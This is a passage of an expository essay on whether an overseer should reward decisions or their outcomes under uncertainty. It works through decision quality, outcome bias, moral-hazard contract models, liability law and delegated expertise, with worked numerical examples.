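# Rewarding choices or rewarding outcomes: how an overseer should give feedback on decisions made under uncertainty

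## Choices, outcomes and luck

Anyone who supervises another person's decisions can respond to the choice or to its outcome. A hospital can discipline a surgeon for operating against the evidence or because the patient died. A fund can pay its manager for careful research or for the year's return. Because luck also affects outcomes, a supervisor who rewards them will sometimes reward people who chose badly. Rewarding choices instead requires the supervisor to recognize good ones. Economists face this problem when they design contracts, psychologists when they study how people judge each other, and, more recently, AI researchers when they decide what to reward in training a model.

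A simple case comes from a 2019 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. Two friends belong to a club with a shared fund. One of them takes a bet for the club that has a 50% chance of winning $10 and a 50% chance of losing $5. Both friends know these odds, and the bet loses. Should the other friend thank the bettor or reproach them?

The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability:

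0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $5 = $2.50

The club could expect to gain about $250 from a hundred such bets, and the stakes are low enough that losing a dollar matters about as much as winning one. So the club should want its members to take this bet whenever they can. This time, however, the club lost $5. The commenter who proposed the case thought the friend still deserved a reward. Another commenter thought the friend deserved a penalty, and had a surprisingly good argument for it.

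### Decision quality

The friend who responds to the bet is the *overseer*, meaning anyone who gives praise, criticism, pay or a penalty (economists say "principal"). The friend who placed the bet is the *agent*, who makes the decision and receives the feedback. The *outcome* is what happened after the choice, and it depends on both the choice and luck. *Luck* is everything affecting the outcome that the agent could neither control nor foresee. *Outcome-based feedback* is a reward or penalty that depends on the outcome, while *choice-based feedback* depends on what the agent did or how the agent reasoned.

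*Decision quality* is how good a choice was given what the agent knew, or could reasonably have found out, when making it. Decision analysts regard this idea as elementary. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that a decision "is therefore a bet", meaning that the stakes and the odds, rather than the outcome, determine whether it was a good one. Baron and Hershey (1988) quote Edwards in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* and conclude that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. Because the definition includes what the agent could reasonably have found out, a bettor who could easily have asked about the odds but didn't cannot claim to have bet well on the odds they imagined.

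One commenter made the club bet harder to judge. Suppose the friend puts the chance of winning at 90% and the overseer puts it at 10%. The club's expected gain is $8.50 by the friend's estimate, and its expected loss is $3.50 by the overseer's. Should the overseer reward the friend for trying to help, or punish the friend for a false belief that cost the club money? On the definition above, the answer depends on the friend's evidence for the 90%. If the evidence was good, so was the bet, even if the overseer's estimate was nearer the truth.

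Baron and Hershey point out that an overseer who does not know what the agent knew can reasonably treat the outcome as a clue to the quality of the decision. Someone who knows only that a space-shuttle programme had an accident can reasonably start by guessing that somebody decided badly. In the original club bet, everyone knows the odds, so the loss is not evidence that the bet was a bad decision. An overseer who thinks less of the bet anyway is showing *outcome bias*, which experimenters have found even in people who believe they should ignore the outcome. When the friends disagree about the odds, the loss is evidence about whose estimate is right. It had a 90% chance of happening if the overseer was right and a 10% chance if the friend was. A third member of the club who had thought the two estimates equally likely should now favour the overseer's by nine to one.

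A good or bad choice can have a good or bad outcome, which gives four combinations. *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026), an Amstat News column by the statistician Mark Otto, names each one, and two versions of the club bet are the examples.

| | The bet wins | The bet loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Good bet:** 50% chance of +$10, 50% chance of −$5 | Deserved win | Bad beat |
| **Bad bet:** 10% chance of +$10, 90% chance of −$5 | Dumb luck | Just deserts |

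Bad beats, or good decisions that turn out badly, also happen in everyday life. Nextgov's *Good decision, bad outcome* (2022) describes a couple who followed Google Maps into a town with closed streets and took far longer than they would have on the main road, though the app saves them time over the long run. In Otto's examples from medicine, a well-designed trial can appear to fail because its sample was small, and a weaker analysis can look like a success by chance. Otto thinks dumb luck, when a bad decision turns out well, does the most damage, because the choice is rewarded before anyone notices what was wrong with it. According to Nextgov, bad beats can also do harm by leading to unfair blame, time wasted looking for mistakes that nobody made, and people sticking with the status quo because they fear regret.

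Real decisions can be hard to place in the table even when the result is known. Otto describes the early years of a scheme that used a statistical model to recommend how freely people could hunt ducks. In a dry year, with few ponds and few ducks, the recommendation was another liberal season. The technical team accepted this, mainly to keep regulators and hunters committed to the method, and found out later that none of the regulatory teams had used the full season. Otto leaves open whether this was a deserved win or dumb luck.

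### Rabbits and expected rabbits

The LessWrong discussion began with "Drive-By Low-Effort Criticism", in which Sebastian Marshall objected to quick, dismissive comments on a 5,444-word post that had plainly taken many hours to write. Commenters then debated whether effort deserves credit of its own, and one offered a parable. One member of a tribe hunts rabbits for a week while another sits by the campfire, and both end the week with no rabbits. The argument for rewarding the hunter anyway is that hunting yields rabbits on average. The reply was that the tribe should reward "rabbits, not expected rabbits", because the hunters will consider the expected yield themselves.

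For the club bet, the same side proposed a reproach for the loss and a reward twice as large for a win. Call the sting of the reproach *p*, so that the reward is worth 2*p*. A friend who thinks the bet will win with probability *q* then expects

2*p* × *q* − *p* × (1 − *q*) = *p*(3*q* − 1)

which is positive whenever *q* is above one third. The club's own expected gain, $10*q* − $5(1 − *q*), turns positive at exactly the same point. So the friend has reason to take the bets the club would want taken and to leave the others alone, and the overseer never has to estimate *q*. If the friend finds a cleverer bet than the overseer could have thought of, the scheme pays for that as well.

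This works if the friend cares about the average reward, not how much it varies, and can estimate the odds fairly well. The overseer must also be able to measure what the club wants and respond to wins as reliably as to losses. The defender of rabbits accepted a similar limit, saying that the argument was about rabbits and things very like them and was not guaranteed to hold for anything else.

The opponents objected mainly to the risk. At even odds the scheme gives the friend either 2*p* or −*p*, which averages 0.5*p* with a standard deviation of 1.5*p*, three times the average. An overseer who judged the choice could give 0.5*p* every time. A friend who dislikes risk enough will take the bet if the overseer judges the choice but turn it down under the scheme, even though the club wanted it taken. The defender answered that a risk-averse person would not be the one attempting the gamble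 anyway. The opponents replied that nearly everyone is risk-averse about nearly everything, since a tenth million dollars matters less than any of the first nine. They added that penalties tend to destroy value, because damaging someone's reputation, unlike making them pay someone, hurts them without enriching anyone else.

One commenter argued that punishing every promising hunt that fails will drive a tribe's hunters away from methods with variable results, and the tribe will catch far fewer rabbits. The commenter conceded that some hunters should still stick to safe methods, because a week in which nobody catches a rabbit could kill everyone. An overseer who cannot survive a bad week therefore should not define a good choice by average catch alone.

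Another objection was that several causal steps separate a choice from its result, and feedback on the result may influence any of them. A hunter who comes home to a scolding might conclude that the valley was the wrong choice, or that hunting was. The feedback then has less effect on the intended choice and some effect on behaviour the overseer didn't mean to change. The defender thought this missed the point, because the overseer wants rabbits and leaves it to the hunter to decide how to get them.

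Much depends on how agents respond to feedback. A calculating agent can work out the steps unaided, but one that learns by association may need rewards along the way. Trainers teach a bird to peck a spot by feeding it first for turning slightly towards the spot and then for each closer approach, because the bird almost never performs the complete act by itself. One commenter thought people learning to write difficult things were in much the same position. The defender replied that relying on conditioning was an admission of defeat for a forum about rationality.

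Both sides also claimed support from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An overseer who rewards approved strategies gives nothing to someone who invents a better one. But an overseer who tries to reward results often ends up rewarding something that is merely easy to count, such as published papers when the aim was scientific knowledge.

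Choice-based feedback works only if the overseer can see the choice and judge it well. The original club bet meets this condition because the odds are common knowledge. In the version with disputed odds, an overseer who judges the choice by their own estimate would punish a friend who may be right. One opponent of the rabbits rule granted that results are much easier to judge than strategies. Another disagreed, at least about forum posts, where it can take less work to see that a writer is making a sensible attempt than to check whether the writer is correct. Choice-based feedback has worked in poker, among reviewers who knew the game better than most overseers know their agents' work. Amstat News describes how Annie Duke learned from a group of the world's best players, who reviewed difficult hands under a rule that the person describing a hand must not reveal what they did or how it ended.

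### Three jobs of feedback

This disagreement arises partly because feedback serves different purposes. It changes what an agent expects before choosing, teaches the agent afterwards, and determines who stays on. The last purpose came up when one commenter observed that employers pay people each month for turning up, whether or not they finish anything. Another replied that people who turn up and finish nothing get fired. Both were right, because monthly pay mostly doesn't depend on outcomes but the decision to keep someone does.

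Paying for output can both motivate workers and change who works at a firm. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied the Safelite Glass Corporation, an American installer of car windscreens, as it moved to piece rates, which pay workers for each unit they complete. Output per worker rose by 44%. Half of that gain or somewhat more came from the average worker producing more. Some of the rest came from changes in the workforce, as the most productive workers left less often and the firm found it easier to hire others like them. The 44% therefore overstates the effect of motivation alone. Luck plays a fairly small part in fitting windscreens, so the study is better evidence that motivation and selection are separate effects than that outcome-based pay works when outcomes are noisy.

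The balance may be different for executives. Lazear (2002), in *Output-based Pay*, argues that tying their pay more closely to company profits is unlikely to get their incentives right, because an executive who works harder still receives only a small part of what the firm gains. Firms might also pay this way for retention or sorting, as the paper's subtitle, "Incentives, Retention or Sorting?", suggests.

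The effect of teaching is harder to isolate. At an autoglass company, Shaw and Lazear found that workers produced 53% more after a year on the job than when they started, and that those who stayed longer had higher output and faster early learning. Practice alone could explain much of the increase, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of feedback.

A single lost bet looks different from each of these angles. Before the bet, the rule the friend expects the overseer to follow is what matters, and a reproach for this loss may be part of a rule that encourages good bets on average. If everyone already knew the odds, nobody learns anything from the loss. The club also has no reason to find another bettor, unless it doubts that the friend knew the odds.

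LessWrong's *Incentives*, a reference page on the forum, counts social feedback as an incentive alongside pay and the risk of legal sanctions. Praise and criticism work like pay and penalties to the extent that the agent cares about them. Marshall's complaint assumed that writers do care, since he expected harsh, hasty comments to lead to fewer posts on the forum even where the comments were correct. Another post there, *Killing Socrates*, quotes someone who had asked writers what would get them to post more and heard that harsh comments were a large part of why they did not. That is one person's recollection, with no count of the writers and no way to tell whether the missing posts would have been any good. Some of those who answered Marshall also said that silence bothered them more than careless criticism did. For such writers a critical comment may be a mild reward, so it is risky to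 assume that results about pay also hold for praise.

There are several kinds of evidence on these questions. Economists have built formal models that derive the best feedback rule from stated assumptions about risk, knowledge and what the overseer can see, and probability theory gives the number of outcomes an overseer needs to tell skill from luck. Laboratory experiments test how overseers judge choices and how agents decide when they expect to be judged. Field trials and records from health care, schools, sport and firms involve real stakes but seldom separate the three jobs cleanly. Experiments in training AI models let researchers change the feedback rule while holding nearly everything else fixed, with learners that have no wages to lose.

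## Formal models of hidden choices and noisy outcomes

Everyone in the club could see which bet the friend took. Economists have mostly studied a harder case, the *hidden choice*, in which the overseer sees only the outcome and must infer what the agent did from it. They call the problem this creates *moral hazard*. For example, an insurer can't ride along with every driver, and most clients don't know how carefully their lawyer read the file.

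A small example shows what the overseer loses by not seeing the choice. An agent can do a job carefully or carelessly. The job has a 0.8 chance of success if the agent is careful and a 0.5 chance if it is careless. Being careful takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of pay, and being careless takes none. The overseer values success enough to want the agent to be careful.

An overseer who can see how the agent works can simply pay 1 for careful work and nothing for careless work, whatever the outcome. The agent is then indifferent between the two, and economists usually assume that an indifferent agent does what the overseer prefers. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) calls this a forcing contract. Adding a bonus for success would expose the agent to luck without benefiting the overseer, since the agent already chooses careful work. This assumes the overseer knows that careful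 work is the better choice. An agent with *specific knowledge*, meaning knowledge about the consequences that is hard to communicate, may know better than the overseer which choice is best.

### Bonuses when pay has a floor

If the overseer can't see the work, pay has to depend on success. Suppose also that the overseer can withhold a bonus but cannot fine the agent. Economists call such a floor on pay *limited liability*, and Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, build it into their basic model by ruling out payments below zero. With a bonus *B* for success, a careful agent expects 0.8*B* − 1 and a careless one expects 0.5*B*. Care is worth the agent's while when

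0.8*B* − 1 ≥ 0.5*B*, so *B* ≥ 1 / (0.8 − 0.5) = 3.33

A careful agent collects this bonus 80% of the time, so the overseer pays 2.67 on average instead of 1. If careful work succeeds only 60% of the time, the bonus must rise to 1 / (0.6 − 0.5) = 10, and expected pay rises to 6. Care still costs the agent 1, but the overseer has to pay more for it because success is now weak evidence of care.

If the careful agent succeeds with probability *p* and the careless agent with probability *q*, average pay is *p* / (*p* − *q*), which equals the cost of care plus an extra *q* / (*p* − *q*). The extra disappears when *q* is zero. If careful work succeeded one time in ten and careless work never did, a bonus of 10 would cost the overseer 1 on average, the same as if the choice were visible. The extra cost therefore comes from what Otto called dumb luck, the careless agent's chance of succeeding anyway.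 Bad beats, where careful work fails, add no cost on their own because this agent cares only about average pay.

The overseer may decide that care isn't worth the price. If success is worth *V* to the overseer, care adds 0.3*V*. When the choice is visible, the overseer should pay for care whenever *V* exceeds 3.33. When it is hidden, the extra 0.3*V* must cover an expected payment of 2.67, so *V* must be at least 8.89. Between these values, the overseer doesn't pay for care even though it is worth more than it costs. If careful work succeeds 60% of the time, that range runs from 10 to 60.

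The overseer also needs to know how often careless work succeeds. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) studies a manager who lacks this knowledge. Suppose the overseer in the first example believes that careless work succeeds 50% of the time, but the true rate is 55%. An agent offered the bonus of 3.33 then expects 1.83 from careless work and 1.67 from careful work. The agent stops being careful, and the overseer still pays the bonus 55% of the time.

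Dütting and colleagues point out that theoretically optimal contracts are often this fragile. Such contracts can also look strange, and some pay the agent less for a better result. In Dütting and colleagues' running example, an outcome is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the overseer. Hard work costs the agent 2 and produces the 7 five times in six, and the 1 otherwise. Moderate work costs 1 and produces the 7 half the time and the 1 half the time. The best contract pays 3 for the 7 and nothing otherwise, because the 7 is the outcome that hard work makes relatively more likely. The overseer keeps 3.5 on average. Giving the agent half of every outcome would leave the overseer with 3 on average, which is not much worse, and the rule could be explained in a sentence.

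### Agents who dislike risk

Most people dislike risk, so an overseer who exposes them to luck has to compensate them for it. The usual model gives the agent a fixed share of the outcome. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), argues for shares over targets with the example of a salesperson on a monthly bonus. Once the salesperson is sure to meet or miss the target, they have reason to hold sales back for next month. With a fixed share, an extra sale always earns them the same amount.

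Let the agent choose an effort *e*, which can stand for care or thought as well as hours. The outcome is *e* plus luck, where luck averages zero and has variance σ². Effort costs the agent *ce*²/2. The agent receives a fixed wage *w* plus a share *b* of the outcome, and values this uncertain pay at its average minus a charge for risk, *rb*²σ²/2, where *r* measures risk aversion. The two sides then get

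agent: *w* + *be* − *ce*²/2 − *rb*²σ²/2

overseer: (1 − *b*)*e* − *w*

The agent raises effort until a little more of it costs as much as it earns, which happens at *e* = *b*/*c*. The wage only moves money from one side to the other, so it drops out when we add the two lines:

total surplus = *b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − *rb*²σ²/2

Setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives the best share:

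*b* = 1 / (1 + *rc*σ²)

An overseer who could see effort would ask for *e* = 1/*c*, pay a flat wage for it and leave the agent no risk, for a surplus of 1/(2*c*). With hidden effort and the best share, the surplus comes to *b*/(2*c*). The best share is therefore also the fraction of the attainable surplus that survives. With *r* = *c* = 1:

| Variance of luck, σ² | Best share, *b* | Effort | Charge for risk | Surplus | Surplus lost |
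|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 80% |

At a variance of 4, most of the loss comes from effort that the overseer no longer finds worth asking for. The agent works at a fifth of full effort and bears little risk. If the overseer ignored the noise and made the agent's pay rise and fall one-for-one with the outcome, the agent would put in full effort, but the cost of compensating it for risk would reduce the surplus to zero at a variance of 1 and to −1.5 at a variance of 4. In the second case, paying a flat wage for no effort would be better.

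These percentages assume an agent who does nothing without a financial reason. Holmström's lecture allows for people who would put in some effort anyway, and weak incentives do less harm in their case. His 1979 paper gives a milder result in an example with a different form, where a repairman's care determines how long a machine runs and the owner sees only the running time. Under the best contract, the machine runs half as long on average as it would if the owner could watch the repairs, and joint welfare falls by a quarter. The direction of the effect is robust, but its size depends on the assumptions.

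### The informativeness principle

Overseers often know something besides the outcome, such as a supervisor's impression or how colleagues fared. Holmström asked in 1979 when such a signal should affect pay. The answer, now called the informativeness principle, is that an additional signal can make both sides better off if and only if it carries information about the agent's choice beyond what the outcome already provides. Formally, a signal *y* is useless when the joint probability of *y* and the outcome *x*, given the choice *a*, splits into two factors:

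*f*(*x*, *y*, *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*, *a*)

The signal depends on the agent's choice only through the outcome. Once the overseer knows the outcome, the probability of each signal value is the same whatever the agent did.

When the signal is the choice itself, the outcome gives the overseer no further information about the choice, because it adds only luck. Pay should then not depend on the outcome, unless the overseer is also risk-averse and wants the agent to share the risk. This is the strongest theoretical argument I know of for choice-based feedback, but it applies in full only when the overseer sees the choice perfectly.

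Most overseers see choices imperfectly, so they should judge by both the choice and the outcome. In the linear model with luck of variance 4, suppose a reviewer grades the agent's work with an error of variance 1 that is independent of the luck. The best mix puts four fifths of the weight on the grade and one fifth on the outcome, which gives a noise variance of 0.8. The two sides then keep 56% of the attainable surplus, compared with 50% using the grade alone and 20% using the outcome alone. A review therefore helps an overseer who has only outcomes much more than outcomes help one who already has a decent review. Outcome bias makes the review less useful, because a grade that partly repeats the outcome adds less information to it.

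Signals about luck also help. The owner should pay the repairman more if the part that failed was outside the repairman's control, and a landlord should not blame farm workers for a crop that a natural disaster destroyed. Comparing agents who faced the same conditions also helps account for luck. But Holmström warns against filtering out everything beyond an agent's control. Oil executives don't set the price of oil, but if a firm removed the price's effect from their pay, they would have less reason to consider the price when they invest.

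The principle also applies to how severe a penalty should be. Suppose a householder's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglars take. The householder should then pay a fixed deductible after any burglary, and the insurer should cover the rest, however large. The size of the loss is no further evidence about the precautions, so it gives no reason for a larger penalty.

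Holmström's result does not establish how much a signal is worth, which matters when reviews are expensive. Cheaper arrangements in the 1979 paper include investigating conduct only after a sufficiently bad outcome and investigating at random. Under the first, the agent's choice can still determine much of what the agent receives, even though the outcome determines whether anyone investigates.

### Punishing only bad luck

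A bonus of 3.33 persuades the agent in the opening example to be careful. The overseer can work this out, and so already knows that the agent took care when the job fails. Withholding the bonus then penalizes only bad luck. Holmström's lecture describes the same oddity in the general model, where the formula for pay looks like statistical inference about what the agent did, even though there is "nothing to infer" by the time the outcome arrives.

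A LessWrong post, *Don't punish yourself for bad luck*, states the paradox in nearly these terms. One commenter replied that the post had it backwards, since the contract also punishes lack of effort. The commenter is describing the situation before the choice, when a careless agent faces a 50% chance of losing the bonus and a careful one 20%, which is why agents take care. The post is describing the situation afterwards, when all the agents have taken care and those who lose the bonus do so through bad luck.

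The paradox mostly holds even when some agents are careless despite the bonus, as in real groups. If 10% are careless, they account for 5 failures in every 100 jobs and careful agents account for 18, so about 78% of those who lose the bonus did nothing wrong. When careful work succeeds only 60% of the time, the figure is 88%.

The post's author applied this to self-criticism. People who remember how hard they tried know what they chose, so they have no reason to blame themselves for bad luck unless they tend to deceive themselves about their effort. Another commenter added that effort is a poor proxy for choosing well, since people can try hard at the wrong thing.

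### The commitment problem

An overseer who believes the agent chose well no longer wants to impose the penalty. The threat of it has already influenced the choice, and carrying it out is unkind and often wasteful. Agents who expect this leniency have less reason to take care. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole modelled a version of this problem in 1990. In their model, after the agent has chosen but before the outcome is known, both sides would gain by replacing risky pay with a flat wage. Because the agent expects this, no equilibrium exists in which the agent is certain to work hard.

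*Rewards and punishments* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2016) studies overseers who make no binding promises and follow their moral feelings after the fact. An agent chooses between a considerate action and a selfish one that harms someone else. The overseer sees what happened to both people, along with some circumstantial evidence, and can then transfer resources between them at a cost. In the paper's numerical example, a bad state follows the considerate action a quarter of the time and the selfish one three quarters of the time. On average, the selfish action leaves the agent with 1 more and the other person with 5 less. An overseer who could commit in advance to penalizing the agent in the bad state would get the considerate action every time, but would then be penalizing an agent who everyone knew had been considerate.

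Overseers who decide afterwards whether to punish, and who care mainly about whether the agent's action was fair, behave differently. They punish only when they think it sufficiently likely that the agent was selfish, a property the paper calls "no punishment without guilt". Such overseers can never eliminate harmful conduct, because if every agent were considerate, nobody would be punished and agents would gain by being selfish.

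The careful and careless agents show roughly how large the effect is. Suppose the overseer penalizes a failure only if the agent was more likely than not to have been careless, which is close to the standard that Chassang and Zehnder describe for American civil juries. Careless work fails 50% of the time and careful work 20%, so the overseer penalizes failures only if at least 29% of agents are careless. If fewer were careless, failures would go unpunished and more agents would become careless. If more were careless, the overseer would penalize every failure, and a large enough penalty would make agents better off being careful. The share of careless agents therefore settles at about 29%. It rises to 44% if careful work fails 40% of the time, and falls to 5% if careless work fails 95% of the time and careful work 5%. Better evidence also restores incentives in Chassang and Zehnder's model,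 and as the evidence becomes nearly perfect, the most considerate equilibrium does almost as well as a binding contract.

Praise for doing more than duty requires works differently in the model, because it can support two stable cultures. In one, overseers expect people to help, credit good outcomes to helpfulness and reward them, so people help. In the other, overseers don't expect help and attribute good outcomes to luck, so they give no reward and nobody has a reason to help.

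In the model, overseers who care more about unequal results than about unfair actions compensate whoever came off worse, whatever the evidence about the agent's choice. Agents can count on this response, and it almost always produces a single predictable equilibrium. But because it ignores the evidence, it falls short of the best contract even when that evidence is excellent. Overseers who blame people for bad luck misjudge past choices, but their threats are believable, while a fair-minded overseer's may not be. Outcome bias may therefore be useful when choices are hard to see, though not otherwise.

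Reputation can also give an overseer a reason to keep a promise, though not if the overseer is a jury that sits only once. Holmström's 1979 paper notes that firms often judge employees by information that no written contract mentions, and suggests that firms honour these unwritten understandings because they care about their reputation in the labour market.

### When noise costs little or nothing

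Much of the trouble so far comes from limits on what the agent can lose. If the overseer in the opening example pays 1.67 for success and fines the agent 1.67 for failure, the gap is still 3.33, so the agent still takes care, and average pay falls back to 1. When careful work succeeds 60% of the time, a reward of 5 and a fine of 5 have the same effect. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that an overseer gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, one who cares only about average pay. The overseer can in effect sell the agent the job for a fixed fee and let the agent keep whatever the work produces.

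For this to work, the agent must be able to afford large losses and be willing to risk them. With the fine of 5, a careful agent loses five times the cost of the work on 40% of jobs, and few employees would accept such terms.

*The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999, written in 1975) gives conditions under which contracts based on outcomes come arbitrarily close to what an overseer could achieve by seeing the choice. In the best-known case, the overseer penalizes only very rare outcomes, but very harshly. Suppose luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and taking care raises the average outcome from 0 to 1 but is as unpleasant for the agent as a penalty of 1. If the overseer penalizes every outcome below 0, careless agents are penalized 50% of the time and careful ones 16%. The penalty must be about 2.9 to make care worthwhile, and careful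 agents suffer an average penalty of 0.46. If the overseer penalizes only outcomes below −3, careless agents are penalized about 13 times in 10,000 and careful ones about 3 times in 100,000. The penalty must then be about 760, but careful agents suffer an average of only 0.024. Lowering the cut-off further, and raising the penalty to match, brings this average as close to zero as the overseer likes.

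Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. It requires unlimited penalties and an overseer who knows exactly how likely extreme luck is. It also assumes that luck follows a bell curve, which makes extreme outcomes very strong evidence about the choice. If bad luck causes disasters more often than a bell curve predicts, a rare outcome can reveal little about the choice.

### Harms larger than the agent can pay for

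Penalties for major accidents are often more than the agent can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observes that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company itself can lose at most $100 million.

Shavell compares two legal rules. Under *strict liability*, people who cause harm pay for it however careful they were, which is outcome-based feedback. Under *negligence*, they pay only if they took too little care, so the court judges the choice. Suppose a precaution costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. It is worth taking because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, someone with only $30,000 to lose would not take it, because it would save them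 only 5% of $30,000, or $1,500. Under negligence, the same person would take it, because it would free them from liability and save them 10% of $30,000, or $3,000. With these figures, people take the precaution under strict liability only if they have at least $40,000, and under negligence only if they have at least $20,000.

Insurance is only a partial remedy. If the person with $30,000 buys full cover, seven tenths of the premium pays for losses that someone else would otherwise have borne, so it can be rational not to buy it. For those who do, the insurer becomes the overseer. An insurer can check for safety devices and set the premium accordingly, but it may struggle to tell how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. When the insurer cannot observe precautions, insurance can weaken the policyholder's motive to take them.

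The alternative is to enforce rules on conduct before anything goes wrong. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between such rules and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. The second and third count against liability for serious hazards to health and the environment, because the harm may exceed the assets of even a large firm and victims may be unable to trace it to its source. Shavell concludes that the law should directly constrain activities that create such hazards.

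Direct rules also have a weakness, which Shavell (1983) models in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. The regulator doesn't know how much harm each party could do, so it sets one standard based on the average risk. The least dangerous parties then spend too much on precautions, and the most dangerous spend too little. Liability leaves the decision to the people who know their own risk, but they take too little care if they can't pay for the harm or might never be sued. When these problems are moderate, the best policy combines the two, typically with a lower standard than the regulator would set alone and with liability leading riskier parties to take more care than the standard requires. When assets or the chance of a lawsuit are small enough, liability adds nothing, and the best policy is to use the standard alone.

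## Formal models of agents who know more than the overseer

Holmström argues that an overseer who sees the agent's choice should ignore the outcome, but he assumes that the overseer knows which choice was right. A hospital manager can watch a doctor prescribe a drug without knowing whether it was the best drug for that patient. When the agent knows more than the overseer about what a choice will lead to, paying for outcomes can work better than paying for choices, even if the overseer sees every choice.

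### The price of judgement

Suppose an agent picks one of two options and the overseer sees the choice. The overseer has a rule that picks the right option 60% of the time. An agent who studies the case picks the right option 90% of the time, but studying costs the agent 0.06, in units where a success is worth 1 to the overseer. The overseer can't tell whether the agent studied, and the agent's pay can't fall below zero.

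Obedience is cheap. Following the rule takes no effort, so the overseer pays next to nothing for it and gets 0.60 per case on average. To get the agent's judgement, the overseer lets the agent decide and pays a bonus *B* for each success. An agent who skips the studying can still follow the rule, so studying is worthwhile when

0.9*B* − 0.06 ≥ 0.6*B*, so *B* ≥ 0.2

The overseer then pays 0.18 on average and keeps 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72, which beats the rule.

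If the agent's judgement is right only 70% of the time, the bonus must be 0.06 / (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.6. The overseer then pays an average bonus of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and keeps 0.7 − 0.42 = 0.28, less than half of what the rule yields. The bonus and the rule leave the overseer equally well off when the agent's judgement is right about 82% of the time.

Paying for particular choices can't replace the bonus. If the overseer rewards agents for following the rule, whatever they could have learned is wasted. Rewarding them for departing from the rule would lead them to depart from it without studying.

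As with hidden effort, much of the cost comes from the floor on pay. If the overseer could charge the agent a fee for the job, it would keep 0.84 in the first case, with a fee of 0.12, and 0.64 in the second, with a fee of 0.36. Judgement would then be worth buying whenever it was right more than 66% of the time, rather than 82%.

Agents who care about the result need a smaller bonus. If the agent values each success at 0.1 for its own sake, a bonus of 0.1 is enough at 90% accuracy, and the overseer keeps 0.81. If the agent values each success at 0.2, it needs no bonus, only permission to depart from the rule.

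### Delegated expertise

Economists call this arrangement *delegated expertise*. *Buying Opinions* (2022) traces the literature to three papers from the 1980s, including Demski and Sappington's *Delegated Expertise* (1987). The agents are, for example, chief executives or pension-fund managers. Their information takes effort to gather and is often hard to pass on, as *Investment, rational inattention, and delegation* observes.

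Demski and Sappington pointed out that getting an expert to gather information can conflict with getting the expert to use it well. For example, a fund manager might have to choose between a bond that gains nothing and a venture that has a 40% chance of gaining $10 million and otherwise loses $10 million. Without research, the venture loses $2 million on average. Research would reveal whether the venture will gain or lose money. It would cost the manager the equivalent of $600,000 and be worth $4 million to the fund on average.

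Suppose the fund pays a bonus for gains but can't fine the manager for losses because of the floor on pay. A manager who takes the venture without doing the research collects the bonus 40% of the time. Doing the research doesn't make the bonus any more likely, and the manager bears the cost of it. No bonus for gains, however large, makes the research worthwhile, so the fund ends up paying the manager to take the venture without researching it.

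The fund can fix this by also paying for a choice. Suppose it offers $1 million whenever the manager picks the bond and $2.5 million whenever the venture gains. Gambling blindly is then worth $1 million to the manager, and so is picking the bond blindly. Research is worth

0.4 × $2.5m + 0.6 × $1m − $0.6m = $1m

so the manager has no reason to avoid it, and slightly more generous terms could make it strictly better. The fund pays $1.6 million on average and keeps $2.4 million. Without the fee for the bond the manager gambles, and without the bonus the manager buys the bond unread.

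*Contracts for acquiring information* (2021) derives a contract with similar parts for one standard way of measuring the cost of research. The contract has a piece rate, a reward or punishment for each decision based on how likely it was to cause bankruptcy, and an adjustment so that the agent doesn't profit merely from lucky circumstances.

### Raith's model

Raith (2008), in *Specific knowledge and performance measurement*, studied an agent who knows something about the consequences of its actions that the overseer doesn't. The overseer can base pay on inputs (measures of what the agent does), on output, or on both. Paying for inputs exposes the agent to the least risk, but the agent has an incentive to use its knowledge efficiently only if its pay depends on output. The overseer should therefore generally pay for both.

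*Multitasking and performance measurement* (Nannerup and Olsen, 2014) builds on Raith's setting. The two sides first agree on pay. The agent's productivity then turns out to be high or low, with equal probability, and the agent receives a private signal of which it is. The signal is right with probability (1 + *k*)/2, so it is no better than a coin toss when *k* = 0 and always right when *k* = 1. The agent then decides how hard to work, and luck determines whether the work succeeds. The signal comes after the agreement on pay, just as a teacher learns how quickly a class picks things up only after starting to teach it, and a contractor learns how difficult a bridge is only when construction is about to begin.

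An overseer who pays only for effort gets the same effort from the agent whether productivity is high or low. But the agent should work harder when productivity is high, because the same effort achieves more.

The linear model of pay gives a simplified version that can be solved in a few lines. Let output be *θe* plus luck, where *e* is effort, luck has variance σ², and productivity *θ* is either 1 + *v* or 1 − *v*. The agent knows *θ* before choosing. Effort costs *ce*²/2 as before, and the overseer can see it. The overseer pays *a* per unit of effort and *b* per unit of output, so the agent chooses

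*e* = (*a* + *bθ*)/*c*

The ideal effort is *θ*/*c*. Setting *a* = 1 − *b* gets effort right on average, and *b* then determines how closely effort follows what the agent knows. The mismatch that remains costs (1 − *b*)²*v*²/(2*c*) on average, and the charge for exposing the agent to luck is *rb*²σ²/2. (This leaves out the agent's risk, at signing, of turning out to be unproductive.) The total is smallest when

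*b* = *v*² / (*v*² + *rc*σ²)

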